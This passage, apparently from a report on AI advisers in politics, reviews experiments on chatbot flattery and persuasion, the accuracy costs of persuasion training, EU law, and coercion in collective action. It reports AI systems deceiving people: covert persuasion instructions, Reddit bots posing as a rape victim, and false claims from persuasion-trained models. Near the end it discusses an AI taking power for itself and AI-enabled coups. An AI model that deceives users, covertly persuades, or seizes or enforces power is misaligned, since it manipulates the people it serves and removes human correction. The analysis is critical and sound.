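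Most researchers expect flattery to push people further towards what they already wanted. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on 1,510 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging a policy that would raise household incomes but cause inflation. Each participant faced ten of these decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

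The ordinary chatbot flattered people. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 kinds of decision. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82.3% expected the two groups to move apart.

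Even by a lenient statistical standard, the groups moved detectably closer on only ten of the 30 decisions and detectably apart on one. The extra flattery weakened the overall effect but did not push the groups further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

People apparently learned something from the 38% of considerations that went against them. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also expect some flattery and discount it. This would explain why extra flattery, which users did not expect, had an effect. People who used AI less than once a week moved less towards the middle, perhaps because they had not learned what to discount.

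A thermometer is easier to correct than the wall builder's adviser, because it does not choose its readings to influence anyone. A flattering chatbot is also easier to correct, as long as its flattery is steady and familiar. Companies seem to have little to gain from making their chatbots more flattering. Participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Given the same opening messages, 102 other models were on average about as flattering as the ordinary chatbot.

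This is good evidence against the idea that flattering advice must entrench people's opinions, but it only partly answers Yarhi-Milo. The participants made small private decisions, most with no more than a few dollars at stake. They had no party to please and no public promise to defend, and had formed their opinions minutes earlier. A president may have held an opinion for decades and can keep rephrasing a question until the answer is welcome, while aides who might object have reasons to stay quiet. In Logg's experiments, national security professionals, who are more like the people around a president, gave outside advice less weight than ordinary participants did. If leaders also give less weight to considerations that go against their opinions, they will get less of the benefit.

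One result also supports part of the warning. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, including on questions of taste and value that had no correct answer. Greater confidence is harmless when someone is deciding how much coffee to buy, but it could lead a president to ask fewer people for a second opinion.

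## How far does AI persuasion reach outside experiments?

A leader who already trusts a chatbot may need little convincing, but an adviser has to persuade everyone else with arguments. By 2026, AI systems could argue better in writing than very skilled people, though nearly all the evidence for this comes from conversations that researchers paid volunteers to have. AI seems to change far fewer minds when nobody arranges the conversation.

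### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

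The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 such conversations.

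| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours in coaching with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written instead. Their scores improved slightly, which could be due to chance, and they remained about four points behind the AI.

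The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its output fell from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very closely. The AI apparently won mainly by saying more, which a person typing live cannot match.

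Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by 21p. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 to divide, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that people giving away fractions of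 a pound may not behave like real donors.

AI's lead over other methods of persuasion is recent. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on 10,417 Americans that two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos made by human campaigners. A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive.

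People's choice of candidate is harder to influence than their opinions about policy. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describe an experiment before the 2024 American election in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements in the two previous presidential elections. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, and the effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

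### Getting people to act

People can agree with a proposal and still not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, therefore had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

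The conversation raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the first, participants also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus payment. These are large effects for such short conversations, although signing a petition takes little effort and the researchers were paying people for their attention.

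The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the two effects had almost no correlation across the 15 combinations of model and instructions. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

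This is probably because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A minister who likes a plan but has not acted on it resembles these existing supporters, so more evidence for the plan may be of little use.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

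A company that wanted to influence its users would probably not tell them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well covert influence works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, once people were used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

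One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to a shift of about one percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The one-point shift could be due to chance.

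Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the users had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of users never saw a mention. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did see the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people who gave the chatbot more openings to make it were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

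The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. For some users in the covert group, the last opening for the argument came weeks before the final survey. Among those with an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of encountering the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. These users may have differed from the rest, so the figure is only suggestive, but forgetting probably explains some of the gap.

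Users with the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make the instructions more forceful, but that might make them obvious. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and newspapers soon reported it.

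Ordinary use might produce even smaller effects than the experiment did, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which they expected opinions to be easy to move. On the other hand, they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model specifically to persuade, or steer it towards biased sources.

### The arithmetic of reach

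To change a population's average opinion, an AI system has to reach people as well as convince them. The immediate change in the average is the share of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on them. If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points and 1% of the population agrees to have one, the average moves by 0.1 points.

That 1% is close to a figure measured in the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues. The researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot's topic was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The advertisement appeared to 8,253 users, of whom 248 took the survey, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message, and 73 sent two or more. Reports of the result say that only 73 of about 8,000 people invited to discuss politics with an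 AI would do so, but the invitation was only an advertisement shown to them.

The figure therefore measures the response to one advertisement, which many of the 8,253 probably scrolled past without reading. It doesn't show that 99% of people would refuse to discuss politics with an AI. An earlier advertisement that offered no money did worse, producing 55 conversations from 14,523 accounts, even counting people who sent only one message.

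The table applies a 10-point effect to both response rates. The last column shows the result if 15% of the effect lasts for several months, as it did in the experiment with the debaters.

| How people come to the conversation | Share who take part | Immediate change in the average | Change after several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers pay volunteers | 100% | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| Advertisement offering $1 | 0.9% | 0.09 points | 0.013 points |
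| Advertisement offering nothing | 0.4% | 0.04 points | 0.006 points |

Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation for votes. If the paid advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, which could decide only a very close national election.

They also estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on their assumption that it would work as well in real life as in their experiments, while the video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect. They took the 1% figure from the lowest of 12 experts' estimates. The median expert expected the video to keep 14%, which would reduce its cost to about $7 per voter and make it much cheaper than the chatbot.

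People also start political conversations with AI themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues more broadly. Even a small share of conversations can involve many users. If every user had ten conversations a week and the political ones were spread at random, about 45% of users would have at least one in a given week. But a minority of users probably account for most of these conversations, and they are likely to have firm political opinions, which are harder to change.

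### Whether field effects will stay small

Sceptics expect AI to keep failing to get people to listen. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). He thinks the difficulty of winning attention will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is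 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 contacted.

The response rate is the most useful of these figures. AI-assisted advertisements differ from conversations with an AI, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls that miss by four points cannot detect an effect of 0.1. Still, the results make it unlikely that AI moved large numbers of voters, even though the experiments with debaters alone might have led one to expect that it would.

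Tadepalli also points to covert campaigns by foreign governments. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five, none of which had gained a real audience. Some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But the report is from 2024, and a successful covert campaign would be less likely to appear in such a report.

Linch accepts much of this. The Forethought assessment puts AI's current real-world persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. But in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), Linch expects AI to become considerably better than the best human persuaders, possibly soon. Linch has since come to think this is somewhat less likely to happen before AI can do all AI research.

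The two sides mean different things by persuasion. Tadepalli focuses on the kind of direct argument the experiments measure. Linch includes deception, building relationships over time, capturing attention and changing what people think others believe. A more eloquent model will gain little if attention is scarce because people have only so many hours. But if capturing attention is a skill, as it seems to be for successful politicians and entertainers, a better model could learn it.

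One piece of evidence from outside the laboratory supports Linch. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. According to Linch, the AI did better at this than about 98% of human users. It also lied freely, posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Nobody had paid or warned the readers, so the study was much closer to real life than a survey. But the forum attracts people who want to hear opposing arguments, so the AI did not have to compete for attention, which Simon considers scarce.

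If AI persuasion has larger effects in the next few years, the most likely reason is probably habit. More people may take political questions to a chatbot they already use, even if they still ignore messages from chatbots they don't know. A company's influence over its own users would then grow even if its model's arguments got no better.

### Ministers and legislators

The experiments above tested members of the public, but officials are in a very different situation. Reaching them may be the easiest part for an AI adviser, since many already use chatbots at work. An adviser also needs to convince far fewer people, since a single changed vote can reverse a committee's five-to-four decision.

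Changing that mind may be harder, though. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The smaller lead is still substantial, but even the better-informed participants were not defending a record or a party's position.

A shift in opinion also matters only if it changes a vote. A legislator who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale of support for a bill still votes against it. Among members of the public who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. But these people could switch sides privately and without consequences, while a legislator who switches has to explain the change to colleagues and voters.

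Field experiments on legislators have mostly involved human advisers, and their results differ. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen New Mexico legislators a poll of their districts about a spending proposal. Those who received it were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect.

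The poll gave legislators information that could affect their re-election, while the lobbyists mostly offered arguments. That difference fits the view that legislators' interests drive their decisions, though two studies are too few to establish it. If it holds for AI, an AI adviser would gain more from finding out what a legislator needs to know than from arguing skilfully. Neither study shows how a legislator would respond to a system that answered every objection within a second, for months.

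Officials also have protection that survey participants lack, because their staff can check claims and their opponents have reasons to expose false ones. But a minister who consults a chatbot alone has no more protection than anyone else, and rivals who use the same model may get the same mistaken claims.

### The cost in accuracy

An adviser that persuades by producing many claims is useful only if the claims are true. The best evidence on their accuracy comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports experiments with 19 language models on 707 political issues. An automated system checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

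Training the models further for persuasion, after their general training, increased their persuasive effect by as much as 51%. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence increased the effect by 27% compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run the research, reports that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive, including the instruction to use facts, also made their claims less accurate.

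An adviser's errors add up quickly when it makes more claims with lower accuracy. In a hypothetical conversation, 12 claims with 90% accuracy would include about one false claim, while 37 claims with 80% accuracy would include about seven. An official who spent an entire 14-minute conversation checking those 37 claims would have about 23 seconds for each.

The audience is unlikely to catch the errors. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants felt they had learned just as much from the false ones.

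However, a model can be persuasive without being less accurate. In the same experiments, accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A developer could reward accuracy as well as persuasion, or have a separate system check each claim before the user sees it. Either measure would probably make the model somewhat less persuasive, because it could use only claims it can support.

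### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of AI influence since February 2025. It prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

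Ordinary persuasion remains legal. An AI adviser may argue as forcefully as possible for a later school day, provided the school committee can inspect and reject its reasons.

The covert chatbot that argued about basic income shows how much the ban leaves out. Hiding its purpose could count as deceptive, but it barely changed anyone's opinion, and it would be hard to argue that a slight change in support for basic income caused significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if a hidden instruction led a health minister to cancel a vaccination programme, because the law covers harm to people other than the person deceived.

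A system trained for persuasion is a harder case, because its developer may not have intended it to deceive, even if the training made false claims more common. It is unclear whether that counts as "purposefully" deceptive, especially if the developer measured the fall in accuracy and sold the system anyway. A government buying an AI adviser doesn't have to wait for a court to decide. It can use the contract to ask whether the developer trained the system to change people's minds, and to require the results of accuracy tests.

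The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, so they face additional duties but are not banned. An AI system that privately advises a minister does not clearly fall into this category, even though it could have more influence on policy.

### Whether an adviser needs to be persuasive

Clear explanation seems to be enough for most of an adviser's work. The AI that was limited to human length and speed still moved opinions by nearly ten points, as much as coached champion debaters did. It made about a dozen claims per conversation, few enough for staff to check before a meeting. The additional four points it gained without those limits came from more material than anyone in the conversation could have checked, so a government that gave up those points would lose little that it should want.

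Explanation will not win over a legislator who understands the plan and stands to lose from it, but the experiments give little reason to think that persuasive training would either. An official who is simply mistaken about the facts needs accurate information they can follow. Making that information more persuasive but less accurate could leave the official with a different mistake.

The case for persuasive skill is strongest when people agree but do not act. Presenting facts was the least effective way to get signatures, while planning when and how to act worked better and required no deception. The American cities that forgot their own successful letters had the same problem on a larger scale. An adviser could have helped them by drafting the next mailing, proposing a date and asking which employee would send it.

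Plain explanation could be a serious handicap when a rival's AI makes many more claims. If the rival's AI gives a minister 37 claims in one evening and an honest AI adviser gives 12, the honest adviser may lose the argument even when it is right. It would be more useful for the honest adviser to identify the few claims on which the rival's case depends and show the minister which of them are false. Training it to produce 37 claims of its own would leave the minister with 74 to check.

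## Does carrying out good advice require coercion, and by whom?

Even if an adviser convinces everyone that a plan would leave them all better off, the plan can fail because each person may gain more by leaving the work to others. Such a plan needs a penalty for those who refuse to do their share. Other plans need only an assurance that enough people will take part, or a payment to those who would lose.

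### A levy, a joint project and a veto

Suppose ten regions share a polluted river. Each can pay 5 towards cleaning it, and every payment makes the river worth 1 more to each of the ten regions. If all ten pay, each receives 10 for its 5 and comes out 5 ahead. But a region's own payment brings it only 1, so paying leaves it 4 worse off whatever the others do. If the other nine pay, it comes out 5 ahead by paying and 9 ahead by refusing.

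An AI adviser could explain this perfectly to all ten governments without changing what any of them had reason to do. A penalty of more than 4 for refusing to pay would change their incentives. If any region that refused were certain to be fined 5, every region would do best to pay, and none would have to be fined.

The regions could try to manage without a fine by agreeing that nobody pays unless everybody does. The threat to stop paying is hard to believe, because if one region refused, the other nine would still gain 4 each by going ahead. An agreement among six regions can hold. Each of the six gains 1, but if one leaves, the other five only break even and may as well stop, so the region that left loses its gain too. If seven pay, one can leave knowing that the remaining six still have a reason to continue. Voluntary agreement therefore stops at six regions. The total gain is 30 instead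 of 50, and most of that 30 goes to the four regions that pay nothing.

The same regions also consider building a flood-warning system, which works only if at least eight of them join. Each region that joins gains 4 if the system works and loses 2 if it doesn't, while a region that stays out gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that enough others join, the expected gain from joining is 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third.

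No region can gain here by letting the others do the work, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether enough others will join. Suppose a region thinks that each of the other nine will decide independently and has a 60% chance of joining. The chance that at least seven join is only 23%, so the region stays out. If it thinks each has a 70% chance, the figure rises to 46% and the region joins. A recommendation from an adviser that all ten trust could easily make that much difference, but it has to be public, because a region that gets the advice in private cannot tell whether the others have heard it.

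Suppose a reform would bring nine of ten regions a total of 100 but cost the tenth 10, and the tenth has a veto. If the nine paid the tenth 20, it would be better off and they would still have 80, so nobody would have to be forced. In practice, the tenth region may exaggerate its loss, or doubt that the payments will continue after it gives up its veto. Each of the nine would also prefer the other eight to pay. Governments usually solve that problem with taxes, which are compulsory, so even compensation may depend on coercion.

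Boston's proposed school timetable would have saved $12 million a year, or up to $1,500 for each signature on the petition against it. The savings could have paid for a lot of after-school care, but some parents' objections were not about money.

### Why ozone was easier than climate

Governments have already faced problems of this kind, with scientists as the advisers. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that protects people from the sun's radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and later agreed to end it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target for wealthy countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below their 1990 level. The United States never ratified it, and by 2003 many countries that had ratified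 it were far from their targets.

The American law professor Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the difference was mainly due to what the United States expected to gain and lose. The ozone figures below come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the climate figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| What the United States could do | Expected American benefit | Expected American cost |
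|---|---|---|
| Join the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Make the same CFC cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Join the Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |
| Make the same greenhouse gas cuts alone | None | $325 billion |

On these estimates, each dollar the United States spent under the Montreal Protocol would return about $170, and each dollar it spent cutting CFCs without other countries would return about $65. The United States was in a much better position than a region on the polluted river, because acting alone was worthwhile. Under Kyoto, each dollar would return less than four cents, which would leave it in a worse position than a region on the river, where every region gains if all of them pay.

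Advice did influence the ozone decision. Reagan's officials disagreed about how far to go until a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. The same administration had gone ahead with tax cuts despite the Treasury's forecast of lost revenue. The ozone study had the advantage of recommending something plainly in the country's interest, when American companies were already making progress on substitutes for CFCs.

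Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty gave them further reasons to join. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that started at $400 million. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, draws on the economist Scott Barrett to explain how such restrictions can turn a problem like the river into one like the flood-warning system, in which each country wants to take part as long as most others do. The restrictions are still coercive because they penalize countries that stay out, but countries impose them on one another without a world government.

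Compensation is harder to arrange for climate change than for ozone depletion. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that rich countries could in effect pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries, whereas the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay the wealthy emitters to stop. Coercion is also difficult because, as Barrett notes in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, no country can be forced to join a treaty, and those that join can withdraw. Barrett considers enforcement the weak point of Kyoto, but warns that tough trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. He would split the problem into separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with the enforcement that suits it best.

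The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on countries' own pledges. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021), Barrett concluded from an experimental game that the agreement fails to assure countries that others will act. Without that assurance, even governments willing to do their share have a reason to wait.

Two treaties are a small sample, and the climate figures were disputed even then. Sunstein uses the figures to show what American politicians believed, and he thinks a better-designed climate agreement would be in the world's interest. But his account also explains why European governments seemed to change sides. Britain resisted controls on CFCs while one of its largest companies was exporting them. It then accepted a Kyoto target 8% below its 1990 emissions when its emissions were already 5% below that level.

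An AI adviser might help most by lowering costs. If cleaning the river cost each region 0.9 instead of 5, every region would pay without a treaty or a fine. The search for CFC substitutes had a similar effect. An AI system that found cheap replacements for fossil fuels could achieve more than one that drafted a perfect climate treaty.

### Recommending a penalty and imposing one

Where a penalty is unavoidable, someone other than the adviser can impose it. An AI system could work out that a fine of 5 would be enough to clean up the river. An elected council would then vote on the fine, officials would collect it and courts would hear appeals. Similarly, the Treasury's tax model helped politicians write laws that the government enforced with fines and prison, but the model had no power over any taxpayer.

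Who imposes the penalty also matters for compliance. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had people play a game in pairs for small sums of money. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 60. Groups of four then voted on whether to fine players who took advantage of a cooperating partner, which would reduce their 60 points to 48. In some groups, chosen at random, a computer decided whether to impose the fine, regardless of the votes.

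The fine raised cooperation 40% more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even among people who had voted the same way. The computer chose at random, so players might react differently to a system with a reputation for wisdom. But other experiments also suggest that people care where authority comes from. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (2011), Baldassarri and Grossman found that people responded more to a monitor they had elected than to one chosen at random.

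Groups can also create an enforcer by consent where none exists. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their power to punish to other members of their group. When everyone kept their own power, free riding continued. When they could transfer it, players who cooperated but did not like to punish gave their power to members who were willing to use it, and cooperation lasted. The groups were small and played for little money.

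### How legitimacy reduces the need for force

If fear is the only reason to obey, even a lawful penalty has to be large or enforced often. Suppose inspectors catch only one in ten of the regions that refuse to pay for the river. For the expected fine to exceed 4, the fine has to be above 40. If a region's leaders also feel that breaking a lawful rule is itself as bad as losing 3, the expected fine only has to exceed 1, so a fine just above 10 is enough. Alternatively, the council could keep the fine at 40 and catch only about one refusal in forty.

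For *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (1990) interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about their views of the police and courts and how far they obeyed the law. He interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, report that the risk of punishment influenced people's behaviour, but that perceived legitimacy influenced it more. A later national survey found the same. They add that a government relying only on rewards and punishments is most fragile in a crisis, when it most needs the public's help and is least able to reward or punish people.

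These surveys leave some doubt about cause and effect. People who respect the courts may obey the law for other reasons, such as their upbringing, and may not admit to everything they have done. A trial by Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, avoided both problems. They randomly assigned 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to either ordinary officers or officers with 40 hours of training in treating people fairly and respectfully.

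The trained officers made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower than on the others, but calls from the public about crime did not fall detectably. Residents of those streets were less likely to think that the police harassed people, but they did not see the police as any more legitimate. On Tyler's account, crime should have fallen because residents saw the police as more legitimate. Officers without the training still did about half the policing on those streets, which may have hidden an effect. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, likewise argue that research has not yet shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding, though people value it for its own sake.

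It is therefore fairly clear that people tend to obey an authority they accept, but much less clear how an authority can earn that acceptance. AI would probably start at a disadvantage. In the German experiment on European Union decisions, participants tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. If that attitude is common, a rule that an AI system imposed by itself would need more coercion to enforce than the same rule passed by a council.

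### Would an AI adviser ever need force of its own?

One argument for giving an adviser the power to coerce rests on three facts about politics. Some people hold out against plans that would benefit everyone. Some problems get worse faster than legislatures can act. And the rulers who could impose penalties sometimes profit from leaving things as they are. When all three apply, even perfect advice may fail unless the adviser can compel people to follow it.

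The best evidence about holdouts comes from Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*. They had people play a game about contributing to a common fund, then grouped the uncooperative players together. Even these groups contributed a lot when the experimenters imposed rules with heavy punishments, but they contributed less when they could vote on the rules. So a group entirely of holdouts may need an outsider to impose the rules. In most countries, though, holdouts on any one question are a minority, and everyone else can bind them through ordinary law. The experiment supports having an enforcer, which states already have, but gives no reason for the adviser to be the enforcer.

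Legislatures can deal with many urgent problems by deciding in advance what to do. A law can require the police to evacuate a valley whenever the forecast flood level passes a certain height, so that nobody has to debate the decision during the emergency. Such laws don't help with emergencies that nobody foresaw. Delay can also do lasting harm. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century, and 13 years passed between Rowland and Molina's paper and the Montreal Protocol. But part of that time went into checking whether they were right. Acting faster leaves less time to notice mistakes, and if an adviser that is right 95% of the time could enforce its advice, it would still enforce five wrong orders in every hundred.

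The point about rulers is the hardest to answer, because a lawful penalty is no use if the only people who could impose it are the ones it would hurt. An adviser can take its case to the public where elections and courts work, but elsewhere good advice may fail completely. If the government is starving part of its own population, that failure does enormous harm.

Yet it is hard to see how the adviser would get its power in such a country. Rulers who profit from the present situation would not give an army to a system that might act against them, although they might well give one to a system that obeyed them. If the AI system instead took power for itself, its subjects would have to rely on its aims being good and staying good, unable to correct it if they were not. Good aims are a premise of the argument, but they are among the hardest things to check about any adviser. Someone who thinks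 a catastrophe can justify overthrowing a government still has a reason to prefer that people do it, because people who use force depend on others who can refuse to help.

### Rulers who no longer need other people

AI could remove that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues feared that this would happen gradually, without anyone intending it, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about a leader or small group doing it deliberately. If a ruler needs eight of ten army commanders to carry out an unlawful order, any three can stop it, provided each trusts the other two to refuse. That check disappears if AI systems loyal to the ruler replace the commanders and their troops. Davidson and colleagues assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, including robots that could fully replace soldiers.

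Cheap surveillance would also make rulers less dependent on consent. Tyler and colleagues argue that threats often fail because governments cannot afford to watch enough people for long enough. If AI raised the chance of catching a region that refused to pay from 10% to 90%, a fine of 4.5 would deter refusal where one above 40 was needed before, and the council would hardly need the region's respect. A democracy could use this to make its punishments milder and more certain, as some criminologists recommend, but a dictatorship could use it to ignore what people think.

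Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose are ways of keeping several people involved. They want developers to build AI systems that follow the law, and outside experts to check those systems for hidden loyalties. They also say that governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person should direct enough of it to seize power. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, so they want them in place early.

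An AI adviser with its own means of enforcement would be the kind of system these safeguards are meant to prevent, whoever it answered to. If the adviser can only recommend penalties, the legislators, officials and judges who would have to apply them can still refuse.

### Helping rivals to trust one another

AI advisers might also reduce the need for force. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines a world in which every government and most citizens have an adviser they rightly trust, and the advisers can all check one another's methods. If an action endangered everyone, all the advisers would warn against it, and each side would know that its rivals had received the same warning. Goldhaber gives the example of a race to build AI that designs ever more capable AI, which governments might agree to stop if it was that dangerous.

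This could work if the rivals' situation is like the flood-warning system, where everyone wants to take part once they expect the others to. If each government would prefer to carry on in secret while its rivals stopped, the situation is more like the river, and an honest adviser would have to tell each government that it would gain by cheating. Advisers could still help by designing inspections that make cheating easy to detect, so that the other governments could penalise it.

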